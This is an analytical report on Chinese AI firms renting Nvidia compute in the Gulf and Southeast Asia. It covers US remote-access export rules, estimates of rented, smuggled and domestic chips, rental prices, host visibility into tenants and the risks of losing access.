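Chinese technology companies have a growing presence in the Gulf, but the published deals show them selling cloud services there, not renting advanced chips from local providers. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in September 2023, according to Zawya's *Huawei Cloud Enables Saudi Arabia’s Path to AI Leadership at LEAP 2025* (2025). Alibaba has two data centres in Dubai, and Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai* describes local companies using its Qwen models through them. Nagraj's *Tencent expects Middle East gaming and super-apps boom* (2025) reports that Tencent expected its Saudi cloud business to grow through gaming and "super apps", which combine many services. Tencent has since obtained a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients.

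The newest project is ByteDance's. In September 2026 its cloud arm, BytePlus, and the Saudi telecoms operator Mobily announced a cloud region in Riyadh. *Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) puts the investment at $120 million to $150 million, while MCIT says it is more than $150 million. Neither amount would buy a frontier training cluster. Speedmatrix agreed to pay about $3.2 million for a GB300 rack. At that price, $150 million would buy about 47 racks, or 3,400 chips, with nothing left for buildings, storage or staff.

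BytePlus could not freely buy those chips anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in its May guidance that sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever the company operates. If Mobily bought the chips instead, the seller would still need a licence because Saudi Arabia is in D:4. These rules do not stop a Chinese cloud company from using older or Chinese-made processors in the Gulf.

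In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity outside China because they expected Washington to tighten the rules, according to three people cited in a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Most details of Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed took nearly three years to come out, so some of these companies may have found a Gulf provider without anyone noticing. Still, a very large hidden tenancy seems unlikely in countries that had received so few chips.

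There is somewhat more evidence of smuggling. In early 2025 a source told Reuters that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The claim rests on that one anonymous source and includes no figures for the UAE's share. Chip exports to the UAE already needed licences at the time, so if the source was right, licensing did not stop diversion.

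### The Gulf under the November rule

Morrison Foerster explains that the remote-access rule restores the formal licence requirement for D:4 countries. This changes little in practice for Saudi Arabia, because BIS kept enforcing the requirement there after shelving the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule changes more in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia and three of its neighbours now need licences too. BIS presented these changes as additions to the existing requirements, so the UAE's exemptions presumably still stand.

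For buyers that are not themselves Chinese, the position is roughly as follows:

| Destination of the chips | Before July 2026 | July to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No licence | No licence | Licence, with an exception for US-headquartered companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| UAE, approved recipients | Licence | No licence | No licence |
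| UAE, everyone else | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The old contrast has therefore partly reversed. An ordinary Malaysian provider now needs a licence for chips that G42 can buy without one.

The separate control on Chinese tenants still applies to G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the control to data centres "wherever located", and places it in a part of the regulations that the UAE exemptions explicitly do not override. A seller needs a licence if it knows G42 will serve Chinese companies above the threshold of 12 million TPP. If G42 takes on such tenants later, it needs a licence itself. The threshold equals about 300 Blackwell chips, less than 1 per cent of the 35,000 that the US approved for G42 in 2025.

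Some suppliers go further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they will not supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. A Gulf neocloud that depends on those sellers would have to turn away even a small Chinese tenant.

### Supervision or a new leak?

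Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the chips will be under closer American supervision there than elsewhere. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says the country has an effective system of its own for controlling sensitive goods. Talal Al Kaissi is chief executive of Core42, one of the two Emirati businesses that benefit from the July change. He says the change will strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

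The United States also has bargaining power. Only it can currently supply high-end chips at scale, so it can make further sales depend on what Gulf governments do, as Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing for computing work that Silicon Valley wants to move abroad. This may help too, because if American companies fill the new data centres, there will be less room for Chinese companies.

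Critics think Washington gave up its supervision for too little in return. Just Security says the UAE made no apparent new security commitments in July and no visible concessions on its relationship with China. G42 reportedly has ties to Huawei. Just Security also notes that the 2025 approvals followed a half-billion-dollar investment by the UAE's national security adviser in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. BIS's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), justifies the upgrade by the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for American operations. Those reasons have little bearing on whether G42 can keep Chinese users out. CEPA doubts that BIS has the staff or money to enforce security conditions even where they exist.

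The supporters have the better case in Saudi Arabia, where BIS still reviews each sale and can refuse the next one. Their case is weaker for G42, because until April BIS has no routine licence application in which to ask about G42's customers. The control on Chinese tenants also works only if G42 reports them or its suppliers find out about them.

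## How much computing power does offshore rental supply?

In spring 2026 Chinese companies were probably renting around a million H100-equivalents abroad, though the real figure could easily be 600,000 or 1.8 million. A million would be nearly 60 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In a newer estimate, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reckons that rental and smuggling together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

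Nobody outside the cloud companies can count the rented chips directly. Aqib Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies. None would tell him, so he estimated the share for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026.

### How the estimates were made

Zakaria started with publicly known clusters and gave each a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow for INF Tech's racks in Indonesia, where the number of chips is known, and much wider for the Oracle cluster that serves ByteDance in Johor, which is the biggest variable in the calculation. He used tender documents and other reports to add ranges for other projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters.

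A simulation repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and added them up. The median total was about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The multiplier can only be a guess. Zakaria says outsiders know least about the neoclouds. He has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity, but doesn't know how many neoclouds agree. His total also includes chips rented inside the United States, so the amount rented in third countries must be somewhat smaller, although Southeast Asia contributes the most.

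In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) sets a lower and an upper bound. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves 16 million, and subtracting what the American frontier labs use leaves 11 million. Accounting for chips with no named owner lowers the figure to about 9 million. This is the capacity that all customers worldwide other than those labs could rent, so it is far above any plausible figure for Chinese use.

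King's lower bound of 670,000 comes from reported deals. She thinks the true number is probably close to that, if the reports are accurate. Her estimate seems a little low, because it leaves out unreported deals, but it could be too high if some of the reported clusters were never finished.

A single site may account for most of this. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, expected the largest cluster that Oracle and ByteDance share in Southeast Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in summer 2026. The B300 is a Blackwell chip with about 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate, so the cluster would come to

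250,000 × 2.5 = 625,000 H100-equivalents.

If the cluster did reach that size, King's lower bound leaves only 45,000 for all other Chinese tenants abroad, and Tencent's deal in Japan would use up most of that. So either the cluster was well short of its planned size when King wrote in May, or her lower bound was too low.

King notes that ChinaTalk's estimate is similar to hers, but the agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate, because both draw on the same small set of press reports and company disclosures. The Johor cluster makes up a large share of any such count, so both estimates are too high if it is half as big as reported, and too low if journalists have missed another one like it.

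### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk also published Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which estimates how much work China's AI systems do and how many chips that would take, rather than counting chips. Running finished models, for everything from chatbots to surveillance, would take about 237,000 H100-equivalents operating around the clock. Corvino assumes such chips are in use 55 per cent of the time, so the work would require about 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000.

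He then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips available to China are doing anything at a given moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

Zakaria's total for all sources, including rental, is also 2.8 million, and the two did not compare numbers until they had finished.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be working. If it is 10 per cent, the total is 5.6 million chips, and if it is 30 per cent, the total is 1.9 million. The estimate also seems to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes them. Corvino's training budget of 298 million chip-hours a year is equivalent to about 34,000 chips running continuously. Adding the 237,000 gives about 271,000 chips at work on average. If those are 20 per cent of all the chips, the total is only 1.4 million.

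In any case, the demand method can't show how much of the total is rented.

### Rented, imported, smuggled and home-made chips

The table gives the main estimates in H100-equivalents. All of them are cumulative and date from April or May 2026.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
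| Rented abroad | About 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million | King |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |

Rental is the largest source in ChinaTalk's figures, at 36 per cent of the total, but its lead over domestic production is well within the margin of error. Rental and smuggling together supply 52 per cent, or 55 per cent with Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling. Both shares are close to Grunewald's "almost half".

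Some commonly quoted statistics leave out rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. This figure covers only chips the companies own, and excludes smuggled ones. Adding a million rented H100-equivalents would nearly double it.

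The usefulness of an H100-equivalent also varies between rows. About half of the legal imports are H20s, which score low on arithmetic but have so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than an H100 for running models. Huawei's chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, which makes them harder to use in large clusters. The big rented clusters contain recent Nvidia chips in professionally run data centres, so the rental figure probably understates their value for training relative to the other rows.

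#### The H200s that mostly did not arrive

ChinaTalk's import figure leaves out the H200 because deliveries were still uncertain in April. The think tank IFP cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November.

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, 60 per cent of them as legally imported H200s. That share equals roughly 480,000 H200s, 12 times as many as arrived.

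Legal imports therefore stand at about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, the total would rise to 1.1 million, slightly more than ChinaTalk's median for rental. A decision in Beijing could change the ranking of the sources within months.

#### Newer evidence on smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled computing power in two ways. The first starts with alleged diversions totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or overstated claims, and then scales them up by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of resellers in China by the amount each handles, which gives 700,000. The 660,000 in the table combines the two estimates.

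ChinaTalk's figure is lower partly because it reflects a different mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The two estimates aren't independent, since both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Megaspeed shows how the same chips can be counted as either diverted or rental capacity. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, among the alleged diversions, but allows that none of them may have reached China. According to Grunewald, Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. If so, the chips belong with the rental capacity or with chips that nobody is using yet. Grunewald adds that two of the eight data-centre operators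 Nvidia said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Most of the newer evidence suggests more smuggling. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025, though it is unclear how much her shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

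SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to up to 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip. At a more realistic 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the total would be one million chips. Their combined computing power would equal that of about a million H100s if they were all Hoppers, or 2.5 million if they were all Blackwells.

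The 1.5 gigawatts comes from a tracking model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) bases the public part of the case on trade statistics. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first.

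The prices are better evidence that these are AI servers. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of an eight-chip AI server and far more than an ordinary one. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips with eight chips each.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar but smaller gap for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled chips can appear in Chinese customs data because selling them is not illegal in China, so importers have less reason to hide them there.

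If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggled chips supply at least as much computing power as rented ones, and perhaps twice as much. But its smuggling estimate runs to November 2026, while ChinaTalk's rental estimate stops in April. Both smuggling and rental had probably grown by the autumn.

#### What this means for tampering

Tampering can give restricted companies the use of only those governed chips they manage to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. If all of those chips had carried perfect locks, China would have lost a lot of computing power, but less than ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies were renting offshore.

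Some of the companies that lost smuggled chips would have turned to renting. There is already some evidence of this in the Wall Street Journal report about engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia, excerpted by OODA Loop. Industry insiders said that smuggling had become harder, partly because of American pressure, and that this was pushing Chinese companies to take their data abroad instead.

### Can Chinese companies train large models on rented chips?

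Latency, the delay before a signal arrives, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using this capacity for large-scale training. Zakaria writes in ChinaTalk that it probably does, which would make the rental figure much less important, but a reader disputed that claim in the comments.

Engineers in China would barely notice the delay when training a model on chips in Johor. Johor is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal needs at least 45 milliseconds to get there and back through optical fibre. That is thousands of times longer than a signal takes between two chips in the same building, but a training run normally takes place inside one site. The company sends the data ahead, the chips exchange their results over the site's own network, and the engineers only send commands and watch the progress.

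If a company tried to split one training run between Malaysia and China, distance would matter, but the volume of data would be a bigger problem than the delay. The chips in a run have to combine their results regularly. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full exchange is two terabytes. Sending that over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, and an ordinary training run needs such an exchange several times a minute.

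Companies' behaviour also counts against the latency claim. Tan's Carnegie Endowment paper notes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. According to TechSpot, Chinese companies favour Nvidia's chips for training and increasingly run the finished models on domestic ones. If latency were the main constraint, one would expect the reverse, since delay matters more when a user is waiting for a reply than during a training run that lasts weeks.

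#### Data that may not leave China

The same reader suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. China requires an official security assessment before a company exports data that the state classes as important, or personal data on very large numbers of people. Carrying the data out on a hard drive also counts as an export.

How much this matters depends on the model. A language model learns mostly from public text and code, much of which is available outside China, whereas a system that recommends videos to Chinese users needs records of what those users watched. Companies also use real conversations to improve chatbots, and the rules may force them to do that training in China. ByteDance has an advantage because TikTok's users, and much of their data, are outside China.

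The rules probably restrict services for people in China and training on user data much more than they restrict the initial training of a large model. But the evidence for this is weak. The reader's comment is an opinion, and companies could just as well be running models in China because domestic chips cost less.

#### Large clusters are scarce

The million rented H100-equivalents are spread over many sites and tenants. Most of the known clusters, including INF Tech's and Tencent's, are far too small for a frontier training run on more than 100,000 H100s. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance would come close to that size. Only the Oracle cluster in Johor, which also serves ByteDance, is clearly large enough, if reports of its size are right.

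Even an accurate total could therefore mislead about how much computing power any one company can use. ByteDance may have access to a cluster about as large as a leading American lab's, while a company like Moonshot has to combine what it can rent from smaller providers.

Fewer than 100,000 chips can be enough, though. Corvino estimates that a dedicated pool of about 128,000 H100-equivalents could do all of China's model training, which is spread over dozens of companies and institutions. He bases this on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for its training run. He raises that figure by half, to 4.2 million, because he suspects under-reporting. 10,000 H100s running continuously would supply that much in about 17 days. V3 dates from 2024, and a frontier model in late 2026 needs far more. But a rented cluster of a few tens of thousands of chips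 can still train a capable model, or support many of the smaller experiments that go into a large one.

Long contracts also tie up much of Southeast Asia's new capacity, so most of the capacity that the estimates count as rented is unavailable to new tenants. In November 2026, ten days before the remote-access rule came into force, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that China was running short of both chips to rent abroad and export-compliant cards to buy.

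## What does renting abroad cost, and what does it expose?

Renting an H100 cost roughly $3 to $4 an hour in autumn 2026, and renting a B200, the Blackwell chip in Tencent's Japanese deal, cost roughly $6 to $8. Tenants who commit for several years usually pay much less, but they have to pay part of the money early and trust a host who can watch the machines, copy what is on them and switch them off.

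### Hourly rates in late 2026

Cloud providers sell chip time in three main ways. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Spot customers get a discount on idle capacity, but the provider can take it back at short notice. Reserved customers commit for months or years.

Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. The medians for early November 2026, in dollars per chip-hour, were:

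| | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | 3.92 | 7.99 | 9.32 |
| Reserved, all contract lengths | 3.26 | Not given | 5.02 |
| Spot (estimate) | 2.10 | 4.30 | 5.10 |

The spot row is an estimate because Sarı gives the discount, about 46 per cent, only for broad groups of chips. Prices also vary widely between providers. An H200 cost $2.09 an hour at the cheapest provider and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. Only 15 per cent of the B200 listings showed confirmed stock, so some of these prices may be for chips that nobody could rent.

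Customers often pay less than the advertised rate. In mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, 22 per cent below the median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same discount would bring the B200 down to about $6.20, close to the $6.75 that the compute-trading platform Ornn reported in September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026).

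The newer B200 isn't really more expensive than the H100 for the same amount of work. The estimates for Tencent's cluster count one B200 as 2 to 2.7 H100s, so its $7.99 price comes to between $3 and $4 per H100-equivalent.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected rents on older chips to keep falling. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.70 to $3.40 an hour for a one-year H100 contract in the first half of 2023, and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10 to $2.70.

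The B200's price rose much faster. On Ornn, it went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. In September, it was nearly three times the March price.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a jump in demand and a squeeze on supply. AI agents that carry out long tasks use far more computation than a chatbot answering a question. Image and video generators added to the demand, as did open-weight models, which many companies run on rented chips. Memory prices soared, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI labs also renewed their leases on old H100s. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

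Tunguz links the price jumps to new models because every major release since September 2025 preceded or coincided with a jump. This is weak evidence, since labs release major models so often that almost any jump will fall close to a launch.

The shortage then eased quite suddenly, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes an oversupply. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that B300 rents were falling by 25 November and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers. The medians in the table predate the remote-access rule, so they are probably somewhat high for anyone who can still rent freely.

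### Long contracts

Most rental by value is under long contracts, whose prices providers rarely publish. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) works out these prices from company disclosures, as annual revenue per megawatt of data centre. CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, gets about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. Three-year contracts at another provider, IREN, bring in more than $20 million. The five-year contracts on file bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

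SemiAnalysis reckons that 100 megawatts can run about 48,000 GB300 chips, or 480 per megawatt. If these contracts are for chips of that kind, the short ones come to

$40,000,000 ÷ (480 × 8,760 hours) = $9.51 an hour,

which is close to the on-demand median for the B300. The three-year contracts come to at least $4.76, and the five-year ones to between $2.31 and $4.45.

Part of that gap may exist only because companies signed at different times, since rents rose so much during 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand, because buyers were paying extra to secure future supply. But on-demand prices were a poor guide to the market that spring, because providers change them only occasionally and SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April.

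### What Tencent pays

Tencent's contract offers a rare look at what a large Chinese tenant pays:

$1.2 billion ÷ 15,000 chips = $80,000 a chip.

Over three years, or 26,280 hours, that is $3.04 an hour. But Tan doesn't give the length of the contract, and the rate would be $4.57 an hour over two years or $1.83 over five.

The ByteDance cluster in Malaysia helps narrow this down. Aolani plans to install 36,000 chips there, in hardware worth $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 a chip. That is the value of the hardware, not ByteDance's rent, which is not public. Spread over five years, it comes to $1.59 an hour per chip. A data hall adds about 23 cents, assuming the price Speedmatrix agreed with YTL and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. A rent of $1.83 would then leave almost nothing for electricity, staff or interest. Tencent's provider may have paid less for its servers, but three years is more plausible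 than five.

Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed give a comparable price. If the $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops was for 249 racks of 72 chips, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex agreed to pay about $61,000 a chip, which works out to $2.33 an hour over three years. The length of that contract is unknown too, and the deal may never have gone through.

Tencent seems to have signed at a good time. Nine months later, $3.04 was less than half of what a B200 cost on Ornn.

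### Do Chinese tenants pay extra?

Chinese tenants probably pay more than others to rent chips abroad, but no public index separates their rates. On a three-year term, Tencent's rate is about 32 per cent above the B200's spot price in March 2026. The difference could be a premium charged to Chinese tenants or the price of guaranteed supply.

In September, the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM, 2026) began publishing daily rental prices for AI chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. These are retail prices only, and SMM warns that actual deals may differ because of factors such as "cross-border compliance". A provider that takes on legal risk or extra checks for a Chinese customer has a reason to charge more.

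Nvidia's limits on its cloud partners add to this effect, because Chinese tenants have to compete for less than half of each partner's business.

Prices in early winter suggest that the rental market and China's grey market were diverging. While B300 rents fell elsewhere in Asia, a server with eight B300s reached $3 million on China's grey market, more than double the American price, according to The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China's grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026). A month earlier, Downing had reported a price of $2.8 million. The newer price is $375,000 a chip, nearly five times what Tencent agreed to pay to rent each B200. A tenant who loses access and still wants the chips may have to pay the grey-market price.

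### Costs on top of the hourly rate

Providers typically want 25 per cent up front on contracts of a year or more, according to SemiAnalysis. On Tencent's terms, that would be $20,000 a chip. Assume the provider credits this against the final payments and Tencent could otherwise earn 8 per cent on the money. Prepaying would then cost about 18 cents per chip per hour. Apex's deposits were $3.45 million for a rack of 72 chips, or about $48,000 a chip, which would cost 44 cents per chip per hour at the same interest rate.

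The bigger danger is losing the prepayment. If a three-year contract on Tencent's terms ends after one year and the provider keeps the whole prepayment, the tenant will have paid $20,000 up front and $20,000 in instalments for one year of use. That works out to $4.57 an hour instead of $3.04.

Reserved chips cost the same whether or not anyone uses them. If they are in use 55 per cent of the time, the share Corvino assumed for chips that run finished models, a rate of $3.04 an hour comes to $5.53 per hour of use. Owners have idle chips too, so idle time matters mainly when comparing a reserved contract with an on-demand one. Some tenants recover part of the cost by subletting, and SemiAnalysis has heard of renters who divide up their clusters to do so.

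**Data transfer.** Large clouds usually charge nothing for uploads and about 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte for downloads, so retrieving a one-terabyte model costs less than $100. But if 15,000 chips rented at $3.04 an hour each sat idle for the nine days it takes to upload a petabyte, the tenant would waste almost $10 million. It can avoid most of that cost by sending the data before the lease begins or by flying engineers over with hard drives.

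**Renters risk interruptions and have less control.** Spot prices are low, but the provider can reclaim a server at any time, and losing one can stop a large training run, which needs all its chips at once. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that company insiders told the Wall Street Journal that renting Blackwells had been costly and operationally awkward. It also mentions queues, shared capacity and limited freedom to customise the system. These problems affect smaller tenants most, since an AI lab that leases a whole cluster for five years can often influence its design and install its own software.

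### What a host can see

A host learns a good deal about a tenant without looking inside the servers. Invoices show how many chips the tenant uses and for how long, and power meters can help show what the chips are doing. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm, whereas the load from a public chatbot follows the time of day.

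A host could estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If Tencent trained one model on all 15,000 of its B200s for 60 days, at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would take about 7 × 10^25 operations, not far below the 10^26 threshold for reporting under the old US executive order.

Seeing the data, code or model takes the provider more effort. On a shared server, the provider runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers, and can usually read a customer's memory through it. Large tenants often rent "bare metal" instead and install their own operating system. The provider still has physical access and usually controls a small management computer in each server that can restart the server or load different software. Encrypting the disks doesn't fully protect the data, because an ordinary chip has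 to decrypt it before computing with it.

Recent Nvidia chips have a confidential-computing mode that shields data in use from the provider's software. The mode must also withstand physical attack by someone with unsupervised access to the machine, so the tenant relies on tamper resistance for its own protection.

### Who could copy the model

The provider's administrators are the most obvious people who could access the rented machines. The landlord's technicians can reach the machines too, and an outside hacker may find a small neocloud easier to break into than the tenant's own network. The host government can also demand access.

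Copying a one-terabyte model would not take long, since it fits on a single drive. During training, the tenant regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, in case the run crashes. Anyone who can read those files unencrypted can take the model before training is finished.

The harm from a stolen model depends on the company. Moonshot publishes its weights, so stealing them would mainly give the thief a head start. Moonshot's training data and methods are more sensitive. For a company that keeps its models closed, the weights are the product. It can limit the risk by training abroad, downloading the weights and deleting all its files from the foreign site. If it also serves users from that site, the weights have to stay there for months. The published accounts of Chinese rentals don't describe a host stealing a tenant's model, though a victim might never notice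 or keep quiet about it.

### What US intelligence law reaches

Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect intelligence about foreigners outside the United States from American cloud providers. The provider's nationality can therefore matter more than the server's location. Similarly, in criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires an American provider to hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant, even if the data are stored in another country.

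ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor is therefore probably within reach of American legal demands, even though it is in Malaysia. A Malaysian or Japanese provider without American operations is much harder to compel. US agencies could still try to hack it or ask its government for help, but neither compels the provider to cooperate the way a legal order does. A Chinese tenant who goes abroad to avoid American surveillance gets much less protection from an American cloud than from a local one.

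### How access can end

The US government can change the rules on renting chips abroad. Under the remote-access rule, data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", in the wording Morrison Foerster quotes. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's work, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, more than ten times the value of Tencent's contract.

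Ninety days' notice is enough to finish many training runs. The tenant can also take its latest checkpoint home, so it mostly loses the ability to train the next model. A sudden cut-off is worse because the tenant may lose all progress since the last checkpoint it sent home, and that checkpoint is of limited use without another large cluster.

Nvidia can force tenants out without any new law by enforcing its 49 per cent cap on Chinese business. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the cap as a share of revenue and quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business". A provider that earns $80 million from Chinese customers and $20 million from others would have to cut its Chinese revenue to about $19 million, a drop of 76 per cent, unless it found more non-Chinese customers.

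The tenant may also lose access because of the provider. In a shortage, the provider can let a contract expire and charge the next customer more. It can also go bankrupt or be blacklisted, as Megaspeed was while holding deposits from Alibaba. A contract may entitle the tenant to compensation, but a court in Singapore or Jakarta cannot quickly replace 10,000 chips.

### Does rental give Washington a window and a lever?

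This exposure is one argument for letting Chinese companies rent. Tan says that cloud access may let US agencies see how far Chinese developers have got, and that it leaves those developers dependent on a service Washington can later cut off. Smuggled chips in an unknown Chinese data centre give the US neither advantage.

Renting chips abroad exposes tenants less than it seems to. Cloud providers are technically able to monitor their customers' workloads but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. Tan notes that tenants can also hide by spreading a training run over several clusters, renting through shell companies and disguising where they log in from. Most of the known Southeast Asian providers are also not American.

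The record so far isn't encouraging. BIS had to open an investigation to learn whether companies like Moonshot were using advanced American chips at all, and officials could have spotted the mismatch in Megaspeed's imports without seeing what the tenants were running. Intelligence agencies may know more than they tell the public or BIS. Tan treats the value of what they learn as an open question.

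The November rule showed that the lever is real. Tan argued in May that the administration "can pull this lever only once", and that using it too early would give up future leverage for small gains. It might also speed up China's move to its own chips, or provoke retaliation. When Washington extended its controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which go into magnets that American defence companies need.

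"Only once" seems too strong, because BIS can apply pressure gradually by granting some licences and refusing others. But a company that has lost a cluster will be slower to depend on the next one.

Supporters of controls argue the reverse, that rental weakens US leverage. Beijing has less need to bargain for permission to buy the best chips while Chinese companies can rent them, so closing the rental route would make export licences more valuable to Beijing. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored a bill to control remote access, calls cloud rental the "weakest link" in the export controls. The strength of both arguments depends partly on how quickly Chinese companies could replace the rented chips. Rental supplied roughly a third of their computing power in spring 2026, so a cut-off would hurt at first, but probably less as domestic production grew.

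### The rush of November 2026

The rush to rent before Washington tightened the rules suggests that Chinese companies took the risk of losing access seriously. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne on 12 November, some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving Nvidia capacity, a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to do so, and smaller AI labs were considering it.

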